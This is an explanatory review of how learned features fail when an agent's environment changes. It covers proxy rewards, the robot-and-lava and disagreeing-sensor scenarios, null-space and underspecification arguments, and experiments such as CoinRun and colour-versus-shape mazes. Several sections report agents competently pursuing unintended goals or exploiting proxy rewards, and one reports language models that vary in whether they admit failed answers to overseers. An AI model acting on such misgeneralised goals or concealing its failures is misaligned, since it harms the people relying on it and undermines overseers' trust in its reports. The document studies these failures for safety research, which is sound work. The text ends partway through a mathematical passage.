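# Agents in changed environments: how novel terrain and disagreeing sensors expose unreliable learned features

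## Features, proxies and changes of environment

An autonomous machine assesses its situation using measurements such as the distance to a wall, the colour of the ground ahead, or the output of a program that classifies terrain in images. Its designers or a learning algorithm select these measurements because they work well in a limited set of situations. When the machine is used elsewhere, a measurement that was reliable may no longer be, and the machine's earlier performance may have given no sign of this. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and AI safety study this problem under names such as distribution shift, reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

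An agent, such as a robot, is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot's work as a loop in which it collects sensor data, combines them into an estimate of where it is and what surrounds it, decides what to do, moves, and takes new readings from its new position. They add that self-driving cars, drones and similar machines inevitably run into situations that nobody could have listed beforehand, and cannot count on a human supervisor to resolve each one.

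The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$ of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r$ that gives every state a number, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps over which the agent plans. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action, for each time step and state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error, using the reward as the score.

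A feature is a measured or learned quantity that an agent uses to judge a situation or choose an action, and designers often build the reward out of features. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use the simplest construction, a weighted sum. For a trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states that the agent passes through, the reward is

$$r(\xi; w) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

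where $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the way and $w_i$ is its weight. In one of their experiments, on a map made of square cells, a target cell counts +1, a dirt cell +0.1 and a grass cell −0.2. A path over three cells of dirt and one of grass to the target then earns 0.3 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.1.

The intended reward is the scoring of outcomes that the designer wants, which may never be written down. The proxy reward is the scoring that the designer writes down or that the agent picks up as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the intended reward the "true" reward, and write its weights as $w^*$ and the proxy's as $\tilde{w}$. The designer needs an agent that maximises the proxy to score well on the intended reward, which doesn't require $\tilde{w}$ to equal $w^*$. She can check the agent's behaviour only in the situations available to her. A proxy can therefore produce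 good behaviour in those situations and still be far from the intended reward, provided that the difference never affects behaviour there.

### Training, deployment and distribution shift

Training covers the situations in which the agent learns or its designer tests it, and deployment covers whatever it meets afterwards. Distribution shift is a difference between the two. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$ and classifies it by what changes. Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ the correct answer for it, such as the kind of ground in the image. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the correct answer for any given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Under label shift, the answers become more or less frequent, but the mix of inputs for each answer stays the same. Under concept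 shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

A system's inputs can change for mundane reasons. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates, and more rain or fog than anyone planned for. They also point out that a system can meet unfamiliar inputs within its intended domain. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's intended domain, but a rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, and the detector may never have learned it.

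### The robot, the lava and the two sensors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob, to travel to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise grass, dirt and the target, and writes a proxy reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Rob does what she wants on this terrain, but she has not considered lava. The authors say they chose lava for dramatic effect, and any terrain that nobody had thought of would do. They devised the scenario, which has two variants, to test a method of inferring the intended reward from the written one.

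In the novel-terrain variant, Rob meets lava. Suppose that Alice's classifier must label every cell as grass, dirt or target. With the weights above, a lava cell gives a reward of -0.2 if it is labelled grass, 0.1 if dirt and 1 if target. None of these values reflects what lava does to a robot. The label depends on where lava's appearance falls relative to the boundaries the classifier drew between grass, dirt and target. If lava is labelled dirt, a straight line through it may well be the best path by the proxy, in which case Rob takes it. Alice's intended reward would have penalised lava heavily, but she never had occasion to write that penalty down.

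In the sensor-disagreement variant, Rob carries two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, for a total of six features. On the training map both sensors are right about every cell, so they always agree. In deployment, sensor 1 classifies some cells as grass while sensor 2 classifies them as the target. (In the paper these cells are lava, so both sensors are wrong.) Three proxies with the same weights as before, divided differently between the sensors, give identical scores everywhere on the training map but different scores on the disputed cells. With all the weight on sensor 1, a disputed cell is worth −0.2. With all the weight on sensor 2, it is worth +1, and Rob may head for it whenever it is nearer than the real target. An even split gives +0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a racing game in which points and winning are correlated while the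 designer is choosing the reward, but not later.

### New readings and new combinations

The lava is a new input, and what the classifier makes of it is arbitrary. The disputed cell is odder, since each sensor's reading is one that it has given many times before and only the combination is new. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a way to make the contrast exact. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the probabilities of a feature value $z$ in training and in deployment, for features that do not themselves determine the right answer. Some values occur in only one of the two environments, so that $p(z)\,q(z) = 0$. Call the set of them $\mathcal{S}$. Diversity shift measures how much probability falls there:

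$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

Other values occur in both environments, and these make up the set $\mathcal{T}$. If they go with different answers in the two places, the result is correlation shift:

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

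Lava is a case of diversity shift, and it shows that a shift can be small by this measure and still do great harm. On the 2017 paper's test maps, 5 per cent of the cells are lava. If lava looked unlike any other terrain, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 0.025, close to the bottom of the scale, but one step onto a lava cell would still destroy the robot.

Sensor disagreement can fall under either heading, depending on whether one considers the readings singly or in pairs. Taken alone, a "target" reading from sensor 2 is a case of correlation shift, because this familiar value used to go with real targets and now sometimes goes with lava. The pair "grass, target" is a new value, because it never occurred in training. A monitor that compares each sensor only with that sensor's own history will therefore find nothing unusual, while one that looks at both sensors together could detect the disagreement.

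In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) define compositional shift as a change in which deployment inputs contain combinations of attributes absent from training, although every individual attribute value occurred in training. In their running example, the training images show waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) describes a model that fitted its training images almost perfectly but failed under such a shift, on images that only rearranged familiar shapes.

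The parallel with Rob's sensors is only partial, though. A waterbird on land is a possible scene with a correct label, and Mahajan and colleagues assume that each combination of attributes produces images in the same way in training and in deployment. In Alice's scheme, a cell is either grass or target, so when Rob's sensors give both readings for one cell, at least one sensor must be wrong. Being able to recombine familiar parts won't reveal which one is wrong, or whether both are.

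Distinguishing the variants also matters in practice. When Ye and colleagues tested algorithms designed to cope with shift on both kinds of dataset, most beat ordinary training on at most one kind. A method that handles unfamiliar terrain may therefore not help when sensors disagree.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named distributional shift, which already had a sizeable technical literature, as one of five practical research problems about accidents. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot uses harsh cleaning materials that worked well on factory floors but could do a lot of harm in an office. If the office contained pets, which the robot had never seen, it might try to wash them with soap.

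In their formulation, a model is trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$, with plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. They wanted the model to perform well on $p^*$ often, and to produce some internal sign when it performs badly, ideally one that leads to cautious action or a request for human input. They worried most about errors that occur without any such sign. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

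They doubted the standard corrections. One reweights each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of deployment count for more. The estimate has a very large or even infinite variance unless the two distributions are close. The problem is worse for lava, because $p_0(x)$ is zero and there is no training example to reweight.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues separated problems of distribution shift, where the designer has the right objective but the data or the model causes the failure, from problems caused by wrong objectives. The lava scenario does not fit neatly into either category. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the lava variant as a negative side effect and the sensor variant as reward hacking, both of which Amodei and colleagues attribute to wrong objectives. Yet Alice's mistake does no harm until the environment changes. *Bridging Distribution Shift and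 AI Safety* (2025) brings the two literatures closer together by pairing specific causes of shift with specific safety problems and looking for methods that address both.

### Three kinds of failure

An agent in a changed environment may lose its skill, keep its skill but pursue the wrong thing, or detect that something is wrong and respond badly.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its skill under one change and misdirected it under another. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside a guide that already did so. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept the view normal but used a guide that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the guide even though it could observe its reward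 steadily falling.

The second result is an instance of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally by two conditions. The agent must receive low reward in the new environment, and its trajectories must be more probable, on average, under a mixture of agents that each maximise some reward than under a mixture of policies that optimise nothing. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise it may fail simply for lack of skill. Both definitions are based on behaviour and do not require the system to contain anything like a desire.

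Rob's drive into the lava looks much like the sphere-visiting agent's failure from the outside, but the error arose at a different point. Alice wrote a faulty reward, whereas the sphere-visiting agent received correct rewards throughout training and still learned a proxy.

Whether an agent loses its skill or misdirects it affects both the harm done and the remedy. In the sphere task, an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that follows the bad guide ends well below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that giving an agent a better model of how the world responds to its actions would probably reduce incompetence, but that if its reward model is biased, the same improvement helps it plan towards the wrong goal. For example, a better path planner would get Rob to the lava sooner.

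Bad responses have had less theoretical attention, and the clearest cases come from driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, a driverless Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. It detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the empty car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely. Detection had worked at least in part, but the filing leaves the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the car underestimated the danger or its software had no stronger response than slowing down.

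Amodei and colleagues suggested asking people as one natural response, but warned that in urgent situations there may be no time to ask. Asking can also cause delays when many agents do it at once, as happened when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day. Sometimes, however, a car first requested confirmation that its choice was safe, under a rule Waymo had adopted out of caution when its fleet was smaller. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Stopping can also disrupt traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several of the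 company's cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and held up the traffic behind them, and that Waymo suspended its service in the city.

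## Why training data can leave a feature's weight undetermined

Rob's two sensors agreed on every cell of the training map, so Alice could not tell from it how much weight to give each one. Linear algebra explains why and shows which further observations would have helped.

### The null-space argument

Write the weighted-sum reward for a single situation as $r = w \cdot \phi$. Put the training data in a table $X$ with one row for each situation and one column for each feature, so that $Xw$ lists the rewards that the weights $w$ give to the training situations. Suppose that some non-zero vector $n$ satisfies $Xn = 0$. Then, for any number $c$,

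$$X(w + cn) = Xw + c\,Xn = Xw$$

The weights $w$ and $w + cn$ therefore fit the training data equally well. But in a new situation with features $\phi$, their rewards differ by $c\,(\phi \cdot n)$, which is nonzero whenever $c$ and $\phi \cdot n$ are both nonzero. The vectors $n$ with $Xn = 0$ form the null space of $X$. A feature's weight is undetermined if some vector in the null space has a nonzero entry for that feature.

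The sensor case can be reduced to two features, each equal to 1 when its sensor, A or B, reports "target" and 0 otherwise. Since the sensors always agree in training, the only rows are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and $n = (1, -1)$ has a zero dot product with both. If a target has reward 1, every pair of weights $(a, 1-a)$ fits the training data perfectly. On a cell where only B reports "target", the predicted reward is $1-a$, which can be anything from 0 to 1 if $a$ is limited to that range, and any number if $a$ is unrestricted.

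A fitting procedure still returns one set of weights, but the choice among those that fit the data depends on the procedure. Minimum-norm fitting picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, here $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which gives $a = 0.5$ and a predicted reward of 0.5. A sparse fit uses as few features as possible, so it puts all the weight on one sensor and predicts a reward of either 0 or 1.

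Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, corrects the weights in small steps. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) note in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it finds the minimum-norm solution in problems like this one if the weights start at zero. Each step is a combination of training rows, which here change both sensors' weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays constant. If the weights start at 0.6 and 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction for the disputed cell is 0.2.

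Lava is a simpler case of an undetermined weight. Suppose that Rob's classifier has an output for lava, unlike the one Alice built. If no training cell contains lava, the lava column of $X$ is all zeros, and its weight can take any value without affecting the fit. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for a ground robot that learns from demonstrations on grass, dirt and road and later meets water. Standard maximum-likelihood methods leave the weight for water at whatever value it had before training. A different starting value might have made the robot avoid the water, but only by chance. Minimum-norm and sparse fitting both set such a weight to 0. Grass has a weight of −0.2 in Alice's scheme, so Rob would cross lava to avoid grass.

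### What further data can settle

More data of the same kind does not determine the weight in either case. A thousand more maps on which the sensors agree would add only copies of $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and a thousand more without lava would add only zeros to the lava column. Testing on held-out data from the same environment does not reveal the problem, because the held-out rows have the same null space.

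One separating example can determine a weight. If Alice includes a cell where only B reports "target", and gives it a reward of 0 because no target is there, then $1 - a = 0$ and sensor A gets all the weight. A single lava cell with a reward of −10 likewise fixes the weight for lava. When the null space has several dimensions, the designer needs at least one independent example for each. The training data then favour A, but A may still be wrong when the sensors disagree later.

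Matters are different if the sensors agree almost always instead of always. Suppose that they disagree in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $N$ training cells, that A is right each time, and that the training rewards carry random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two weights must add up to 1, the least-squares estimate of $a$ has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon N}}$$

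With 10,000 cells and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the whole estimate depends on ten cells and the standard error is about $0.32\sigma$. The data do decide, but only weakly, and other parts of the procedure can easily overrule them. Many procedures add a penalty on large weights, for example by minimising

$$\varepsilon(1-a)^2 + \lambda\left(a^2 + (1-a)^2\right)$$

The solution is $a = (\varepsilon + \lambda)/(\varepsilon + 2\lambda)$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, $a$ is 0.52, although the disputed cells all fit best with $a = 1$. Collecting ten times as many cells would reduce the standard error but would not change this value unless disputed cells became a larger share of the data.

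### Underspecification in neural networks

The rewards and predictions of a neural network are not usually linear in its weights, so the argument above does not apply directly. D'Amour and colleagues call the general version of this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training environment.

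They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Some image classifiers for skin cancer, for instance, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved accuracy in training, so the most accurate predictor had to use them. Under underspecification, a predictor that uses the right features scores as well as the others, but the training procedure does not favor it.

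One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with a duration of ten days gives the same growth rate, 0.2 a day, as a transmission rate of 1.2 a day with a duration of one day. But about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5 per cent in the second. The model is nonlinear and exactly right for the simulated data, but the early observations are still consistent with very different forecasts.

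Genetics provides a real case of near-perfect correlation. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any one variant from each such group. Researchers used records from a predominantly British population to build 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants. All did about equally well on other British records, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best predictor on British data was a poor way to find one that also worked well on people from other backgrounds.

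Image classifiers that differ only in their random seed can perform almost equally well on ordinary test images but differ more on altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times with different seeds on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. It was much smaller for some other changes, such as 0.3 points for altered brightness. Average accuracy on the pixelated images fell to 19.7 per cent. Underspecification explains the differences between the networks, but not this drop, which they all shared.

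The paper also includes a proof about a simplified network with a random first layer, in which training adjusts only the second. Two such networks with independently drawn first layers have indistinguishable errors in the training environment, but a small shift chosen to harm one can triple its error while barely affecting the other. The proof assumes random inputs of a particular form, a linear target, and numbers of neurons and training examples that grow without limit in a fixed ratio. It shows that such weaknesses exist, but a natural change of environment might not expose them.

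Researchers can also produce rival predictors on purpose. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained several models while pushing them to rely on different features, and reports three that gave identical answers to most training and validation questions about images but used different visual clues. The solution that ordinary training tends to reach depends on the network and the training method as well as the data.

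*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds the same instability in how language models report failure. Repeated runs of one reinforcement learning procedure produced models that were equally accurate but differed in their tendency to acknowledge a failed answer. Changing only the low-level details of the computer's arithmetic could change what a model learned to report. The evidence is weaker for larger models, because their accuracy also varied more between runs. Still, a designer who checked only accuracy could miss a change in what a model tells its human overseer.

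Reward models have the same problem. They are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use their scores to train or steer language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. At the largest size, accuracy on held-out dialogue data averaged 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But two models whose initial training used different seeds disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 new answers.

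Some disagreement between reward models is harmless. People's choices reveal only the differences between answers' scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a question changes neither the model's fit to the data nor its ranking of the answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tested whether such constants could explain the disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data, and found that they could not.

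### Partial identifiability of rewards

A reward is partially identifiable if several rewards would fit the evidence even after infinitely many observations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what several kinds of evidence each leave undetermined about the reward. These kinds include expert demonstrations, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, and comparisons between trajectories.

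They stress that the ambiguity is often harmless. For instance, one can assign a number to every state and add to each step's reward the number of the state reached minus that of the state left, with a small adjustment if later rewards count for less. These additions cancel along any route except at its ends, and the best policy stays the same. More generally, if the agent will act in the environment where it learned, most of the kinds of evidence they study are enough to find an optimal policy.

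A different part of their results applies to lava. Even infinitely many demonstrations, or infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories, do not constrain the reward at all on transitions that the agent cannot reach in the training environment. The proofs assume a finite number of states and people who choose exactly as the learning algorithm expects. Real people don't choose that way, so in practice the evidence may also be misleading about the transitions it covers.

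Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for environments that respond differently to the same actions. Suppose a step in training lands Rob on dirt or on grass with equal probability. Demonstrations reveal only the step's average reward. If the average is 0, the rewards for the two outcomes could be 0.1 and −0.1, or 10 and −10. If Rob then gets better wheels and the step always lands on dirt, its reward could be 0.1, 10 or any other number. This result requires a reward that can take a separate value for every combination of state, action and next state, so that other steps onto dirt provide no information about this one. A reward built from shared features is less flexible, so the training data constrains it more.

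For that linear case, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a version of the null-space argument that covers whole trajectories. Let $\Delta\Phi$ be the difference between the total features of two trajectories. A person who prefers the first reveals that $w \cdot \Delta\Phi \geq 0$. Now take a direction $u$ at right angles to every feature difference possible in the training environment. For the intended weights $w^*$ and any $k$,

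$$(w^* + ku) \cdot \Delta\Phi = w^* \cdot \Delta\Phi$$

so no demonstration, comparison, correction or emergency stop in that environment can tell $w^* + ku$ from $w^*$. If a second environment allows a feature difference that is not at right angles to $u$, then a large enough $k$, with the right sign, reverses a preference there. The theorem assumes perfect feedback and known features that both environments share. It also shows only that a harmful alternative exists, since a small $k$ may reverse nothing.

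Feedback can provide little information about lava even when the map contains it. In the same paper's experiments on small maps with lava, randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it, which made many comparisons uninformative. Emergency stops were more informative because they tended to occur just before the agent entered the lava.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to finite data. They bound the agent's regret in a new environment by the sum of two terms. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the best possible policy would there. The first term shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no training environment reveals, and adding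 demonstrations does not reduce it. They assume a linear reward with known features and an expert whose degree of randomness is known.

Their simulations support this. After 100 demonstrations in one environment, the worst regret across 1,000 unseen environments was 0.18. Spreading 100 demonstrations in turn over ten environments, all about equally different from each other, reduced it to 0.03. When the ten environments differed unevenly, spreading the demonstrations reduced regret only from 0.24 to 0.20.

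How much an undetermined weight matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure this by the largest error that any reward compatible with the feedback could cause. In their example, a learner estimates how strongly a simulated person prefers one driving policy to another. The true figure is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so they do not show which policy the person prefers. An estimate based on an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64, whereas the midpoint of the range, 0.2, is wrong by at most 0.82.

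By the same reasoning, if $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the minimum-norm estimate of 0.5 for the disputed cell's reward has the smallest worst-case error. It can still lead the robot to choose badly. Dirt is worth only 0.1, so a robot that scores the disputed cell at 0.5 will prefer it to the path, even if the cell is lava.

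## Which features trained agents follow when features conflict

Training data may not determine how much weight an agent should give each feature, but the trained agent still acts on a particular weighting. To find out what it is, researchers build situations in which features that coincided during training call for different actions, and record what the agent does. They usually have to look at the agent's movements as well as its score, because a low score can result from either a wrong goal or lost skill.

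### The shifted lava bridge

One of the earliest tests of this kind also used lava. It comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small environments for studying safety problems. An agent has to get past a lake of lava to reach a goal, and the only difference between the training and test maps is that the bridge over the lake is one cell higher or lower in the test. In training, an agent could succeed either by looking out for lava or by memorising a route.

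Agents trained for a million steps with Rainbow and A2C, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 respectively on the test map. Some ran straight at the lava, and may have been following a memorised route. Others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode, which serves no goal. The result is therefore better evidence that the agents lost skill than that they pursued a wrong goal.

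*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models also scored far below zero on this test before any training on it, and did well afterwards. An island environment from the same collection was harder to learn. The smaller models headed for the water, probably because entering the water and reaching the goal both end the episode. Agents lose a point for each step, so entering the water quickly scored better than wandering for a long time, and training reinforced the mistake even though the reward was correct. A model with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal in one training run, but not consistently across runs.

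### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network has no reward to maximise and learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, treating an effect of braking as its cause. When that network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, which happens only after it has braked.

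The car is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same expert demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action added to the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the networks that saw the previous action played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

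Other researchers found a similar result in a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that was given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that was not (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, lower is better). But it also collided more often, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though both figures varied widely. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot expose this problem because the earlier actions in them are the expert's. In deployment, the network's own earlier actions, including its errors, become part of its input.

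These experiments measured scores, not intentions, so a low score might look like lost skill. The evidence for a shortcut comes from comparing networks whose only difference was an extra feature that should have helped or had no effect.

The problem is still open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later instances, such as driving policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped. Each has needed its own fix or expensive further expert queries, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another. Some researchers attribute these failures to covariate shift amplified by feedback rather than to causal confusion. The paper also describes a network that can match part of its training target exactly by copying an input. More data will not remove that shortcut, because it solves the imitation problem exactly.

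### CoinRun and other games

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

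An agent that only runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. This small advantage could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

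An agent that had learned to go right would behave the same in these levels as one that had learned to go to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Their agents combined a critic, which estimates future reward, with an actor, which uses those estimates to learn which actions to choose. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

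An agent can learn to follow a proxy that matches the reward imperfectly. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

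Shah and colleagues found a case in which the agent changed its own environment. The agent earned points for apples, lost them when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. Once its shields had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The training data contained evidence against this behavior, since apples brought reward and shields never did, but a policy that overvalued shields lost little reward in 25 steps. Even so, the agent collected fewer shields than a policy that always preferred them would have.

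### Colour and shape

In the games above, the agent had to choose between an object and a place, or between two kinds of object. Langosco and colleagues also tested two properties of the same object, colour and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

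Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. They found that shrinking the images given to the agents made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In a simplified maze without this flaw, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. When the line was green, many agents went to the line and others to the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed used in training.

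They attribute this to the way a screen makes yellow from red and green light, which the agent receives as separate channels. An agent that detects the yellow line through the green channel will also respond to a green line. An apparent preference for shape can therefore be a preference for a colour channel, arbitrarily picked up in training. The account is incomplete, since an agent's choice between red and green lines explained only 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

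### The 2026 maze study

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such choices follow rules that make them predictable from an agent's training. Their mazes are eight cells by eight, and the agent sees them as images. The agent gets +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The goal has one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 possible goals.

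They trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. The tests used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to seek. Each test maze held two objects, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

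To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its favourite in the remaining pairs 89.7 per cent of the time. This figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents had mostly kept their skill and had something like a stable ranking of unfamiliar objects, even though training did not reward consistent choices between them.

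Agents tended to follow shape over colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Of all the features, the cross had the most influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least.

Earlier goals also affected agents' later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it barely learned to value the new one. For example, an agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. When goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the result considerably.

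### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with "latent policy gradients", a small model that imitates the training process without training the agent. It represents an agent whose network has 4.8 million parameters as a list $w$ of ten numbers.

Each object has a list $\phi$ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes, equal to 1 for the features that it has and 0 for the others. The agent's value for the object is

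$$v = \phi \cdot Sw$$

where $S$ is a table, the same for all agents, that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $p = e^{v}/(1 + e^{v})$. With two objects, it reaches $a$ with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

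Simulated training raises $p + \tau h(p)$ in small steps. The term $h(p)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and $\tau$ sets how far the agent falls short of perfect reliability. Without a second object, each step changes $w$ in proportion to

$$(1 - \tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

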